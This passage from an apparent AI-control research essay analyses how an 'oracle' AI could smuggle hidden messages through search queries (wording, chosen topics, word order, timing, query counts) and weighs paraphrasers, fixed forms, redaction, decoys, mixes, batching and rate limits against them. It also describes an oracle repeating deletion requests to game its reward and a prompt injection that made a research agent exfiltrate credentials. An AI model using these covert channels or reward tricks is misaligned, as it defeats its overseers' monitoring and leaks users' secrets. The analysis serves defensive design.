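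Twenty queries of eight words come to about a kilobyte, so at that rate only about 3 bits of information hidden in their form would survive. This estimate is probably too optimistic for an oracle, because the rate is an average over long, chatty answers and the encoders date from 2023. The rate also depends on a second defence, a check that penalises suspicious-looking answers.

The check is needed because a paraphraser can't reliably distinguish odd details that are real from those that encode a message. In one case, the encoder set a story in a town called NNOLMH, and the paraphraser kept the name. Each letter was one of 32 possible symbols, so the six letters carried 30 bits. Roger and Greenblatt estimate that if the decoder and the paraphraser each independently detect an n-bit message with probability q, about nq(1 − q) bits get through on average. With n = 30 and q = 0.9, that is 2.7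 bits per answer.

Paraphrasing barely lowered the quality of the mathematics answers but cost 8% on the general instructions.

### What the 2026 measurements add

Anwar and colleagues also express their measure of hidden content, the extra benefit to a reader who knows the code, as a share of that reader's total benefit:

gap = 1 − (benefit without the code) / (benefit with the code).

A gap of 0 means that both readers benefit equally, and a gap of 1 means that only the reader with the code benefits.

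In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use private code words in its written reasoning about coin flips. The gap between how much this text helped readers who knew the code and how much it helped readers who didn't was 0.93. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers left the gap at 0.91, whereas one trained to shrink it reduced it to 0.06. The second paraphraser did this by translating the code, which raised the accuracy gain for readers who didn't know the code from about 4 percentage points to 48. Readers who knew the code still gained about 51 points.

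For someone monitoring a model's reasoning, that is a success. For an oracle's queries it could make matters worse, since the search company would receive the message in plain words and need no code. Designers should therefore test a paraphraser by what the recipient can still learn. (A plain message does at least give the proxy a chance to recognise it and refuse the query.)

Anwar and colleagues also tested two untrained paraphrasers on six simple encodings, each of which hid a single yes-or-no fact in a summary of a loan application. A decoder read all six perfectly before paraphrasing. A mild paraphraser, instructed to keep every detail, defeated only one encoding, and the decoder was still right 84% to 100% of the time on the other five. An aggressive paraphraser reduced accuracy to between 38% and 74% on encodings in formatting or wording (guessing gives 50%), but accuracy stayed at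 95% or above on the two encodings in the summary's meaning. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) also reports messages that survive content-preserving paraphrase.

The aggressive paraphraser also damaged important content in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the encoding. In one case it misreported annual expenses as monthly.

These results are consistent with the 2023 figure, because one surviving bit per text is within the limit of 2 bits per answer. But they show that the limit offers little reassurance when the whole secret is one bit. Suppose a yes-or-no signal is still readable 74% of the time after paraphrasing, and the oracle repeats it in all 20 queries. If the errors are independent, an observer who takes the majority reading will be right about 99% of the time. However, Anwar and colleagues planted their encodings deliberately, and they note that codes that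 emerge on their own in training may be messier and easier to destroy.

### Short queries and words that have to stay

Nobody in these experiments paraphrased search queries, which are far shorter than loan summaries. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) cites an analysis of roughly 15 million searches on MSN in which the average query had 2.4 words and 90.3% had fewer than five. Amani and colleagues found that agents condense long prompts into far fewer terms. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, agents' queries were mostly about as long as people's.

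A short query has little room to hide a message in its phrasing, but a larger share of its words may be ones that the proxy can't change. A search for the 2020 online traffic growth of Lee's Market needs the name and the year, and changing either would bring up the wrong pages. A four-digit number that the proxy must keep can carry log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, more than the oracle's entire answer. Quoted phrases are even harder to paraphrase, because the point of quoting a phrase is to find those exact words.

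The proxy can check the source of such words. It might allow a name or number only if it appears in the user's question or on a page the oracle has read. This would stop an invented name like NNOLMH, but it would also stop some legitimate searches, because a model can often produce relevant names that appear in neither place. Ning and colleagues traced 54% of newly introduced query terms to pages retrieved earlier in the session. The rest include ordinary words, which the proxy can reword, and terms from the user's question, so the rule could block far fewer than 46% of new terms.

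The check limits the length of the hidden message but doesn't remove it. If the oracle has read pages that mention 64 companies, its choice of which one to search for can carry 6 bits.

### What perfect paraphrasing leaves

Even if the paraphraser is perfect, an observer who can distinguish 1,024 information needs can get up to 10 bits from the meaning of each query, or up to 200 bits from 20 queries.

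This is about 90% less than the 2,080 bits that arbitrary strings of words could carry. But if the oracle kept to sensible-looking queries, choosing one of the 1,024 needs and then one of 1,000 wordings, each query would carry about 20 bits, half in its meaning and half in its wording. Perfect paraphrasing would then remove only about 200 of the 400 bits.

An honest oracle uses much less than this because the question limits what is worth looking up, but a dishonest one can choose what to look up based on its value as a signal.

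### The loss in search quality

Most evidence on how rewriting queries affects search comes from engineers trying to improve the results. The effect varies a lot by subject. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) had a small language model rewrite queries for three collections and scored how high the relevant documents ranked in the first ten results. The score fell by 9.0% for finance questions, rose by 5.1% for COVID-19 questions and hardly changed for scientific claims.

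Changing one word can greatly raise or lower a query's score. When the rewriter changed "transfer stock into my Roth IRA" to "rollover stock", the score dropped from a perfect 1 to 0, because the relevant page used only "transfer". Changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19" raised another query's score from 0.32 to 0.87, because most of the documents used the newer name.

Giving the proxy more freedom to rewrite queries presumably destroys more hidden messages, but it also does more harm to search quality. On the finance questions, rewrites that preserved all technical terms harmed 23.6% of queries, while rewrites that were free to expand and clarify harmed 42.4%. The proxy also cannot safely leave some queries unchanged. Kotte's attempt to predict which rewrites would do harm was only slightly better than chance, and an oracle could write its messages in whatever kind of query the proxy exempted.

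Other studies mostly find losses too. In *Out of Style* (2025), every kind of rewording lowered performance, by 6.48% on average for politeness and by as much as 40% in one case for formality. In *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025), rewriting helped weaker search models but consistently hurt the best one, so the loss could grow as search engines improve.

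The choice of paraphrasing style can limit the loss in retrieval performance. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) compared three ways of restating the same queries across four search systems. A semi-technical style reduced performance by 8% to 14%, while the effect of a keyword-heavy style ranged from a 2.4% loss to an 8.8% gain. A proxy that reduces every query to keywords would also leave less room to hide a message in the phrasing.

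It could then sort the keywords alphabetically. The order of eight different words can carry log₂ 8! ≈ 15.3 bits, or about 306 bits over 20 queries. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (2021), changing the word order lowered the average score by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sorting would do more damage to queries whose meaning depends on word order, such as who sued whom.

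The same paper found that merging the results of several rewordings reduces the losses. A proxy could do this by sending three paraphrases of each query, though an observer would get three chances to read any signal the paraphraser missed.

All these figures describe single searches. An oracle that gets poor results can search again, so its final accuracy may fall less than the search scores do. But each new search carries up to another 10 bits of meaning.

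### A fixed form in place of free text

The proxy can fill in a form instead of writing a new sentence. Suppose the form has fields for one of 4 companies, one of 32 topics and one of 8 time periods. The proxy reads the oracle's request and selects a value for each field, and a fixed template turns the values into a query. The form allows 4 × 32 × 8 = 1,024 queries, so each query carries at most 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 bits.

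The total over 20 queries is again 200 bits, but this limit doesn't depend on trusting a paraphraser. Even if the model that fills in the form can read the oracle's code and tries to pass the message on, it can only choose among 1,024 queries, and a simple program can check every field against its list.

| How the query goes out | Most the wording can carry over 20 queries | What the limit depends on |
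|---|---|---|
| Oracle's own text, any words | 2,080 bits | Query length and vocabulary |
| Oracle's own text, sensible queries only | About 400 bits | The oracle avoiding suspicion |
| Free paraphrase | 200 bits | The paraphraser removing all form |
| Form with 1,024 combinations | 200 bits | A program checking the fields |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of data by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no value carries at most 1 bit, a value from a fixed list a limited amount, and free text has no limit. The paper uses this ranking mainly to control what untrusted text can pass to an agent, but it applies equally well to what an agent sends out. The paper's guarantees don't cover timing or the order of an agent's actions, which need separate controls.

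Older work on network traffic supports the idea. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) studied guards that alter messages in transit. They concluded that such a guard can completely eliminate certain hidden channels in structured data, where rules define what each part means. The limits of human perception make this harder with unstructured data.

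A single free-text field undoes most of this protection. *Causality Laundering* (2026) proposes automatic length limits for the text fields in an agent's tool calls, including 50 characters for optional fields. With 64 possible characters, a 50-character field can still carry 300 bits, nearly three times as much as a whole query in the running example. A field limited to a short list of permitted values carries far less.

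The form's weakness is that someone has to foresee what the oracle will need. A form for company finances might cover most questions on that subject, but no one would have given it a field for the recurring childhood nightmare that identified Melissa Marr. A paraphraser could have handled that search easily. Forms therefore suit an oracle that answers many similar questions. Free paraphrase is better for open-ended research, but its limit on hidden messages is much less certain.

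The proxy can lower the form's limit further by taking some values from the user's question. If the question names the company and the period, the oracle chooses only the topic. This leaves 5 bits per query, or 100 bits over 20 queries.

Neither method protects a secret that the query's plain meaning reveals. *ArguShield* (2026) notes that a tool call can follow its required format and still include values it shouldn't disclose alongside those the task needs. The search for one rival's pension debts fits the required format but still reveals the takeover target. To prevent that, the proxy would have to change the query's meaning.

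## Removing private meaning from queries

Even a perfect paraphrase of "Firm B pension deficit" reveals to the search provider which rival the company is looking at. To protect that secret, the proxy has to search for something else, or the operator has to keep the secret from whatever writes the queries. Either can make the search less useful.

### How harmless queries add up

Checking each query separately isn't enough because of the mosaic effect, in which queries that each reveal little can together reveal a lot. Suppose an observer wants to know which of 1,024 companies an oracle works for, and each query fits only a quarter of the companies still in question. One query suggests a grocer, and the next a business with online sales. Each query reveals only 2 bits, but the bits add up, and after five queries only 1,024 / 4⁵ = 1 company is left.

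In the Lee's Market example, the leak comes from a link between queries. After finding the private figure of 15%, the agent might search for the year in which Instagram's content share was 15%. That query reveals private information only because the earlier two were about Lee's Market's growth.

*As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher's collection of papers can reveal a confidential research direction even if every paper in it is public. Letting the oracle search freely for public material could therefore still reveal private information.

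### What MosaicLeaks measured

Gurung and colleagues built each of their 1,001 tasks as a chain of two to seven questions, with later questions depending on earlier answers. In 790 of the chains, some answers are in a company's private files and others are on public web pages. The researchers rejected a question if a model's trial searches for it never included the fact linking it to an earlier question. The tasks therefore strongly encourage an agent to put private facts into its queries, although it can solve them without doing so.

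The test distinguishes three levels of leakage to the observer, a second model that sees only the web queries:

- Intent leakage means that the observer can work out what the agent is researching.
- Answer leakage means that the observer can answer a question about the private files when asked it.
- Full-information leakage means that the observer can state a true private fact without being given the question.

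The overall leakage rate is the share of runs in which the observer gets at least one private answer or fact fully or partly right. It excludes intent leakage. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Version of the model | Chains solved | Overall leakage | Intent | Answer | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
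| Original, with a privacy prompt | 44.5% | 25.5% | 39.1% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Trained for task success alone | 59.3% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 28.5% | 17.1% |
| Trained for success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 24.2% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Trained for both, all named entities removed | 52.6% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The privacy prompt, which warned the model about leaks, seems to have worked mainly by making it search less. Its effect also varied a lot between models, with leakage falling from 9.7% to 1.9% for Gemma4-31B-IT but staying at about 40% for StepFun-3.5-Flash. When Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, told a shopping agent not to use irrelevant information, its disclosures of irrelevant personal details even rose, from 58.9 to 86.0 per 100 actions, though the test covered only 13 invented shoppers.

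Training for task success alone made leakage worse, probably in part because the model learned to search more. It sent an average of 7.4 web queries per chain instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more queries to analyze.

### Training against combinations of queries

To train for privacy as well, Gurung and colleagues added a penalty based on a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability P that a set of queries leaks something private. If w is the newest batch of queries and W is the recent queries including w, the penalty is the larger of

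max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

and

max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5)).

The first expression catches a batch that leaks by itself, and the second catches one that leaks when combined with earlier queries. For example, if the new batch has a leak probability of 0.3, the earlier queries 0.4, and all of them together 0.9, the first expression is 0 and the second is 0.4. Leakage was 15.1% after training with only the first expression and 6.5% after training with both, so checking each batch separately misses much of the leakage.

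The trained model sent 5.1 web queries per chain, more than the original model, but the share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. It solved almost as many chains as the model trained only for success, which suggests that many of the private details in the original queries didn't help the search.

### A more capable observer

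The observer in these tests was StepFun-3.5-Flash. When Gurung and colleagues replaced it with Anthropic's Opus 4.7, the leakage rates on the same 100 chains rose from 38.3% to 52.0% for the original model, from 49.7% to 75.7% for the model trained for success alone, and from 7.3% to 14.3% for the one trained for both goals.

The difference in intent leakage was much larger. For the model trained for both goals, StepFun worked out the research questions in 19.0% of runs and Opus in 75.7%. Some of this gap may come from scoring, because each model judged its own guesses and Opus tended to give higher scores for intent. But even a much lower rate would be a problem for the company planning a takeover, because it needs to keep the subject of its research secret.

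The test is also narrow. The private files describe only three companies, and a trivial fact counts as much as a damaging one. StepFun both wrote the list of private facts and supplied the labels for training the classifier, so the trained model may have learned partly what StepFun tends to flag. Nobody checked by hand whether every recorded leak was real. Compared with training for success alone, the privacy training also reduced leakage in two other small models, but the largest had only 7 billion parameters.

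Careless leaks do happen outside such tests. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* describes a commercial agent, Perplexity Comet, copying users' conversation histories into other companies' search boxes in September 2025.

### Redacting names

Redaction removes private words from a query. Gurung and colleagues tested two versions, both using an ordinary program that recognises names, dates, numbers and similar items. The milder version removed the company's name and any other such item the model had already seen in the private files. With the original model, this reduced leakage from 34.0% to 11.6%, and the share of chains solved hardly changed. An operator could add this filter without training a model.

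The stricter version removed every such item, whether or not it was private. This reduced the original model's leakage to 3.8%, but the model solved 42.5% of chains instead of 48.7%. The share solved by the model trained for both goals fell by 5.5 percentage points. Some loss is unsurprising, because a search for the year in which Instagram's content share was 15% contains little useful information without the name and number.

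Redaction by type also leaves in secrets that aren't names or numbers. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) tested Presidio, Microsoft's redaction tool, on requests that people might send to an outside AI model. At least one unnecessary private detail remained in 89.6% of the general requests. On medical exam questions, the tool removed facts needed to answer them, and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 64.2%.

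Whether a private detail should be removed from a query depends on the task. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a peanut allergy matters when someone asks for hiking snacks but not when they ask for a program that renames files. They trained a small local model to keep what the task needs and drop the rest. It left unnecessary details in only 8.0% of the general requests, but a separate AI judge rated 39.6% of the model's rewrites as still containing clues that could together identify the person. The model also sometimes invented private details, such as a pet Chihuahua for a sick child.

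A simple program is more reliable than a model for the final substitution. In *PAAC* (2026), a local model proposes which values to hide, and fixed code then replaces them. The paper recommends hiding too much rather than too little, because a leaked secret, unlike lost usefulness, can't be recovered.

### Generalising

A proxy can also replace a detail with a broader category, such as "Lee's Market" with "regional grocers". This usually keeps the query more useful than deleting the detail would. *PromptPET* (2026) combines generalising with redaction, replacement and added noise, and reports 3.3 times as much privacy per unit of lost usefulness as earlier methods. Its tests were on requests to AI agents, so the figure may not hold for search queries.

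In the running example, the proxy can drop the company and the period from the form, so the oracle chooses only among the 32 topics. Each query then carries at most 5 bits, or 100 bits over 20 queries, not counting timing or the choice of results. Copying the company and period from the user's question gives the same limit but sends the target's name to the search provider, so only the first design hides the takeover.

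The drawback is that a search for "pension debts in the industry" may not find the target's own accounts. If it does, the oracle still has to read them, and opening one rival's report reveals the target that the query concealed. Roh and colleagues found that agents can disclose more through navigation than through typed text. On Amazon, one agent openly disclosed irrelevant details 905 times through clicks and other navigation, and 182 times through typed text. The proxy should therefore fetch the same pages for all four rivals and let the oracle choose among them locally.

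Generalised queries can still reveal private information when combined. In the example with 1,024 companies, each query alone fit hundreds of companies, but five together identified one. A proxy therefore has to track what all its past queries reveal together.

### Adding decoys

Decoys are false queries that the proxy sends along with the real ones. Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) describe TrackMeNot, a browser extension from 2006 that hides a person's searches among automatic ones built from text found on the web. Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, showed that a search engine could defeat it with standard machine-learning classifiers and a short history of the user's searches.

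Modern decoys may be more convincing, because a language model can write them. Jeong and colleagues ran whole decoy research tasks alongside the real one. In one case, they paired a request about helping a friend with depression with a comparison of yoga and meditation for better sleep. An observer who saw only site names and traffic patterns tried to reconstruct the user's request. A judge's score for the reconstructions fell from 0.415 to 0.190 with one decoy. More decoys added little; the score was 0.210 with three and 0.175 with five. Decoys also reduced the accuracy of guesses about a user's work by 24.3%, but they didn't affect guesses about habits. A search provider could probably pick out the real task more easily, because it sees the full queries.

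Decoys work best when the possible secrets form a short, known list. If the proxy sends every query about all four rivals, it sends 80 queries instead of 20, but the search provider can't tell which rival is the target. The proxy should use all four every time. If it paired the target with one randomly chosen rival each week, the target would appear in each of the first five weeks, while any particular decoy would do so with probability 1/3⁵, or 1 in 243. Follow-up queries are harder to hide. If only the target faces a certain lawsuit, a query about that lawsuit reveals the target even when the proxy sends it with all four names.

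Decoys needn't reduce accuracy, because the oracle still gets its real results. But they increase its influence on the world, because every false query puts load on other people's machines and may trigger the same alarms or automatic edits as a real one. Visiting fewer sites may protect against a network observer with less traffic. Jeong and colleagues found that report quality stayed almost the same with 10% of the usual sites, while the score for reconstructing the request fell to 0.225.

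### Keeping secrets from the query writer

The surest way to keep a fact out of a query is to hide it from the program that writes the query. *AirGapAgent* (2024) divides an assistant into two parts. The first sees all the user's private data and selects the minimum that the task requires. The second talks to outsiders and sees only that selection. Outsiders can't send anything to the first part, so even if they completely fool the second, they get only the selected data.

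Costa and colleagues keep private results in sealed variables, which the planning model can refer to by name without reading them. A separate program fills in the values just before a tool call, so a private value could still end up in a search. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a rule that prevents this by letting data leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. Under this rule, no private value can be sent to a public search engine.

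A simpler approach is to work in stages. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, suggests researching the public web first and then making a second call that has access to private data but not to the web. This loses nothing if the public part of the question doesn't depend on the private part. In the Lee's Market example it does, because the agent needs the private 15% to know which year to look for. The first stage could instead collect Instagram's content share for every year, and the second could pick the year with 15%. That works for a short table, but not when the private fact could lead to any of a million pages.

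Removing irrelevant data beforehand can even improve results. When Roh and colleagues deleted irrelevant personal details from shopping requests, task success rose by up to 17.9 percentage points, though in many of these runs the agent itself reported whether it had succeeded. But an oracle that needs its private files to decide what to look up would probably lose accuracy without them.

### A system that wants to send a message

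The agents in these experiments had no reason to inform the observer. They leaked private details through carelessness, mostly because the details seemed useful for the search. Measures that worked by changing these agents' habits may fail with a system that is deliberately trying to send information to the observer.

Privacy training penalizes only the leaks that the classifier detects, and the classifier caught 76.3% of the leaks in held-out examples. A system trying to send a hidden message could keep its reward by using a code that the classifier can't detect, and training might even push it towards one. The 6.5% leakage rate is therefore weak evidence of how much such a system would leak.

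A prompt injection can make an agent leak private information deliberately rather than through carelessness. In Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, injected text made ChatGPT's research agent send private information to an outside search tool, and the agent combined a service's name and its login details from several files into one query. Checks outside the model protect against this better than relying on the model itself. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) argues that a model can't reliably enforce secrecy in a context an attacker can manipulate. *GapLeak* (2026) found that instructions to use only necessary data partly reduced disclosure but lowered task success, whereas a check at the moment of sending removed most unauthorised disclosure with no further loss of task success.

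Such a check can stop a system from copying a secret into a query, but not from encoding it. Suppose the proxy allows only the 32 topics, and the oracle and an observer have numbered them from 0 to 31. The oracle can reveal that Lee's Market grew by 15% by searching for topic 15. The query contains no names, figures or private information, and it uses only 5 of the 100 bits. Decoys might obscure this signal, but only if something other than the oracle chooses them.

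Separating the part of the system that searches the web from the part that sees secrets is the measure that carries over best, because a program can't send a fact it has never received. But the part that sees the secrets must not choose the searches, or it can encode the secrets in them. Doing the public research first meets this condition, provided that no later stage can request more.

Even then, separation protects only the files. The oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke feared is dangerous because of what it works out for itself, and it could put that into a query without access to any private data. To prevent this, the operator would need a different, trusted model to write every query from the user's question and the public pages it finds, with no input from the oracle. Unlike people choosing pages in advance, that model could follow up on what it reads, so it might find something like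 the Melissa Marr interview. But the oracle would have to answer using only the evidence found by a model that is probably weaker.

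## Batching, fixed schedules and rate limits

Paraphrasing, forms and redaction all act on the text of a query. They leave the oracle free to signal through the timing, order and number of its queries, and to react to what it reads. Four further controls address these, and it is easy to confuse them:

- Grouping means that the proxy collects several queries and sends them together. This removes no bits by itself, but it limits how often the oracle can react to results.
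- A fixed schedule means that the proxy sends queries at times the oracle can't change, which closes the timing carrier.
- Shuffling rearranges the queries within a group, which closes the order carrier. A proxy can also mix them with other users' queries, which hides who sent each one.
- A cap limits the number or length of queries. It closes no carrier completely, but it puts a ceiling on the total.

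### Fixed times and dummy queries

In the twenty-query example, timing can carry up to 118 bits. To remove them, the proxy holds each query and releases it at a time set beforehand, say on the minute. Outsiders then see the same times whatever the oracle does, so timing carries 0 bits.

This works only if a query goes out at every scheduled time. If the proxy skips a slot whenever the oracle has nothing ready, observers can see which slots are filled, and that pattern can carry up to 20 bits over 20 slots. The proxy should fill the gaps with dummy queries, which it must write without the oracle's help. Dummies also fix the total at 20, so the number of queries no longer carries its 4.4 bits.

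Page requests need the same treatment, because a network observer could recognise a dummy query if no page request followed it. The proxy can fetch all ten results of every query, real or dummy, and let the oracle read them locally. That also removes the 66 bits that the choice of result could carry, but websites receive 200 page requests instead of 20.

Random delays are an alternative to a fixed schedule. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a handbook for the US National Computer Security Center, describes "fuzzy time", which adds noise to the clocks that programs can read. Fuzzy time slowed one computer system by only 5% to 6%. But noise reduces the capacity of a timing channel without eliminating it, and an oracle's research rarely depends on the exact second of a search, so a fixed schedule seems the better choice.

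### Shuffling a group

If the proxy also uses the form with 1,024 combinations, 20 queries carry at most 200 bits, including any information in their order. If the proxy waits until it has all 20 and sends them in random order, observers learn only which queries are in the group. When all 20 are different, this removes the log₂ 20! ≈ 61 bits that their order can carry and leaves about 139. Sorting them alphabetically removes the same information and is easier for an auditor to check.

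The proxy can shuffle only the queries it holds at the same time. With four groups of five queries, shuffling removes 4 × log₂ 5! ≈ 28 bits, and with ten pairs it removes 10 bits. If the oracle sends its queries one by one, shuffling removes nothing.

### Mixing with other users' queries

Chaum (1981), in *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*, worked out how a group of messages can hide its senders. The aim was to conceal who writes to whom, and when, even from someone watching the whole network. Chaum's solution was a computer called a mix. Each user encrypts a message so that only the mix can open the outer layer. The mix collects a batch of messages of equal size, discards repeats, removes the outer layer and sends the batch out in sorted order. An observer sees everything that enters and leaves but can't match the two. (The mix has to discard repeats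 because an observer could match an item that appeared twice on both sides.)

Users can also send messages through several mixes in a row, so that one honest mix is enough to keep the secret. To hide how many messages are real, each user puts the same number into every batch, adding dummy messages where needed. A version that uses fewer resources adds a random number of dummies, but Chaum warns that it may allow statistical attacks.

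Several organisations could send their search queries through a mix, and Chaum's untraceable return addresses would let the results come back. The search provider would still read every query, but if 50 organisations took part, a search for a rival's pension debts could have come from any of them. That protects the company planning a takeover fairly well, unless it is the only one of the 50 with a reason to make that search.

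Mixing gives less protection against a deliberate message. To read one, a receiver first has to pick out the oracle's queries. If all 50 organisations use the same form and send 20 queries each, the batch has 1,000 queries and each of the 1,024 combinations appears about once on average, so a code is hard to read. But the oracle could use combinations that nobody else is likely to choose, and in free text one unusual word would be enough to mark its queries.

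Mixing also takes time, because the mix has to wait for enough users. If the mix sends one batch an hour, an oracle that searches in 20 separate rounds waits 20 hours.

### What a single batch cuts off

If the proxy requires all 20 queries before it sends any, no query can depend on an earlier result, which breaks the feedback loop between the oracle and the world. If the agents on the German wiki had been limited to one batch, they couldn't have found out which of their test edits worked. Batching also makes prompt injection less dangerous, because the oracle has no queries left by the time it reads an instruction to send out private data.

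A single batch doesn't prevent influence that the oracle can plan without seeing any results. The oracle described earlier, which predicts a page's visits, knows a request that has an even chance of deleting the page. If it puts ten copies of that request in the batch, the page survives with probability 1/1,024, so the oracle can answer almost 0 without checking. Its expected reward is about −15,900, compared with −250,000 if it leaves the page alone. Six copies give the same expected reward as leaving the page alone, and seven give a higher one. A proxy that drops repeated requests, as Chaum's mix does, would stop this version of the strategy.

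The order of the requests also matters. If the proxy keeps the oracle's order, the oracle can put one deletion request first and a visit to the page second. It then learns the outcome in time for its answer, and its expected reward is −125,000, as in the loop. If the proxy shuffles the requests and the oracle can't tell which ran first, the expected reward falls to about −2.8 million, and the oracle does better by leaving the page alone.

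### The price of writing every query in advance

The oracle can't search for a name it hasn't found yet. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a question about where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed a band. The question names neither the performer nor the city, so a system has to find out that *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, then that Drew's band formed in Toronto, before it can look up the bus terminal.

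On MuSiQue, a set of questions that chain facts in this way, a single search with the original question found all the necessary passages for 46% of two-step questions, 7% of three-step questions and 1% of four-step questions. The best results for methods that search step by step were 83%, 46% and 18%. With the same language model, 41.2% of answers were correct using the single search and 62.9% using Kang and Li's step-by-step method. These figures overstate how much an oracle would lose by batching, because it could put 20 different queries in its batch.

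*Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Its system either wrote all its sub-questions in advance or, where a later one depended on an earlier answer, wrote them one at a time. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the given and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question set | All in advance | One at a time where needed |
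|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 39.4 | 49.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.2 | 64.4 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 63.6 |

Each set had only 200 questions, so the small reversal on HotpotQA may be due to chance. Most HotpotQA questions have just two steps, so the possible loss is smaller.

Batching doesn't make the answers to some questions worse. To find out which of two people is older, a system can look up both at once, because the question names them. Lee and Lim's system recognises such comparisons and writes all their sub-questions together. When they made it work through comparisons one sub-question at a time, as it does for other questions, its results got worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where 82 of the 200 questions are comparisons. An operator could therefore allow several rounds only for questions that need them.

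Searching in several rounds can help even when the total number of searches barely changes. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) tested an agent that looks for the program files relevant to a reported fault. The agent did better when it could continue after its first group of searches, even though it averaged only 2.06 searches instead of 2.00. Telling an ordinary agent to search in parallel doesn't help much. In *ParallelSearch* (2025), that instruction left accuracy on step-by-step questions about the same or lowered it, in one case from 87.8% to 79.2%.

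Most of these tests used small or older models. A stronger model may be able to name who made *Darlings* without searching and include Toronto in its first batch, so it could lose less from batching. But even a strong model probably couldn't have planned the search that led to Melissa Marr.

### A few rounds instead of one

The proxy can allow a few rounds with several queries in each, as a middle option between a single batch and unlimited searching. Lin, Liew and colleagues (*W&D*, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 BrowseComp questions, varying the number of rounds and the number of calls per round, where a call is either a search or a request to read a page. With no calls, the model answered 8% of the questions correctly.

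| Most rounds allowed | 1 call per round | 3 calls per round | 8 calls per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 48% | 56% |
| 25 | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| 50 | 60% | 66% | 65% |
| 100 | 66% | 68% | 63% |

With 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little. Still, 25 rounds of three calls scored about as well as any setting with more rounds. The number of rounds seems to matter separately from the number of calls, since 25 rounds of one call scored higher than ten rounds of three.

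Lin and colleagues also found that grouped calls can improve reliability. When a page-reading tool failed on a document about university tuition and returned made-up answers, the agent that had made several calls detected that the answers conflicted, while the agent that made a single call accepted the first one.

*CHART* (2026) compared two agents with a budget of about 25 searches each. The one trained to send several per turn was more accurate than the one trained to send one at a time. Training each agent for its own way of searching may explain why grouping looks better here than in Lin and colleagues' results. Either way, grouping itself seems to reduce accuracy little, and most of the loss comes from having no feedback at all. Four rounds of five queries would let an oracle react to results three times, but it could also use those chances to test the world and adapt.

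Another compromise is to plan every query in advance, leaving blanks for names that aren't yet known. In *Plan Before Search* (2026), an agent commits to a full list of steps before it retrieves anything, then inserts names as it finds them. For a question about the winner of football's 2007 Ballon d'Or, it first finds that Kaká won, then uses his name in the next query. With an oracle, a trusted program could fill in the blanks, so the oracle would make all its choices before reading anything and later queries would still contain the right names.

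Such plans can go wrong. Kang and Li tested LogicRAG, which plans its sub-questions in advance. On the *Darlings* question, it searched for the city where "the performer" formed a band before it had found the performer. It answered 49.5% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, about the same as two older step-by-step methods (50.0% and 51.0%) but far below the best one. A malicious page could also supply the name used in the next query, although it couldn't make the program add private data that the program doesn't have.

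### How a low rate adds up

Moskowitz and Kang express the speed of a channel as the information per symbol divided by the average time per symbol. For a search tool with a rate limit, that comes to the number of queries allowed per period, r, times the bits per query, b. Over T periods and k copies of the oracle, the ceiling is

r × b × T × k.

Capping query length lowers b. For example, limiting free-text queries to four words instead of eight lowers the maximum from 104 bits per query to 52. A rate limit lowers only r, so the total number of bits still grows as long as the oracle runs.

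Old security standards show how strict a limit might have to be. The table gives the intervals between queries that correspond to the rates in *A Guideline on Covert Channels* and to a stricter rate that Gligor suggests for a particular case.

| Rate | Role | Form query (10 bits) | Free-text query (104 bits) | Total in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | "High" above this | Every 0.1 seconds | Every second | 394 megabytes |
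| 1 bit per second | Usually acceptable below this | Every 10 seconds | Every 104 seconds | 3.9 megabytes |
| 0.1 bits per second | Auditing advised above this | Every 100 seconds | Every 17 minutes | 394 kilobytes |
| 0.002 bits per second | Gligor's limit for a short-lived key | Every 83 minutes | Every 14 hours | 7.9 kilobytes |

Gligor says that no specific policy justifies the limits of 0.1 and 1 bits per second, and argues that the limit should depend on the secret. In one example, the secret is a collection of 10,000 satellite images of crops. Even at 10,000 bits per second, a leak would release only 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, so Gligor considers that rate tolerable. In the other, it is a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours. The key would leak in under 11 minutes at 0.1 bits per second, and the limit would have to be about 0.002 bits per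 second to protect it for the whole session. At that rate, an oracle would need about 28 hours to send 20 form queries.

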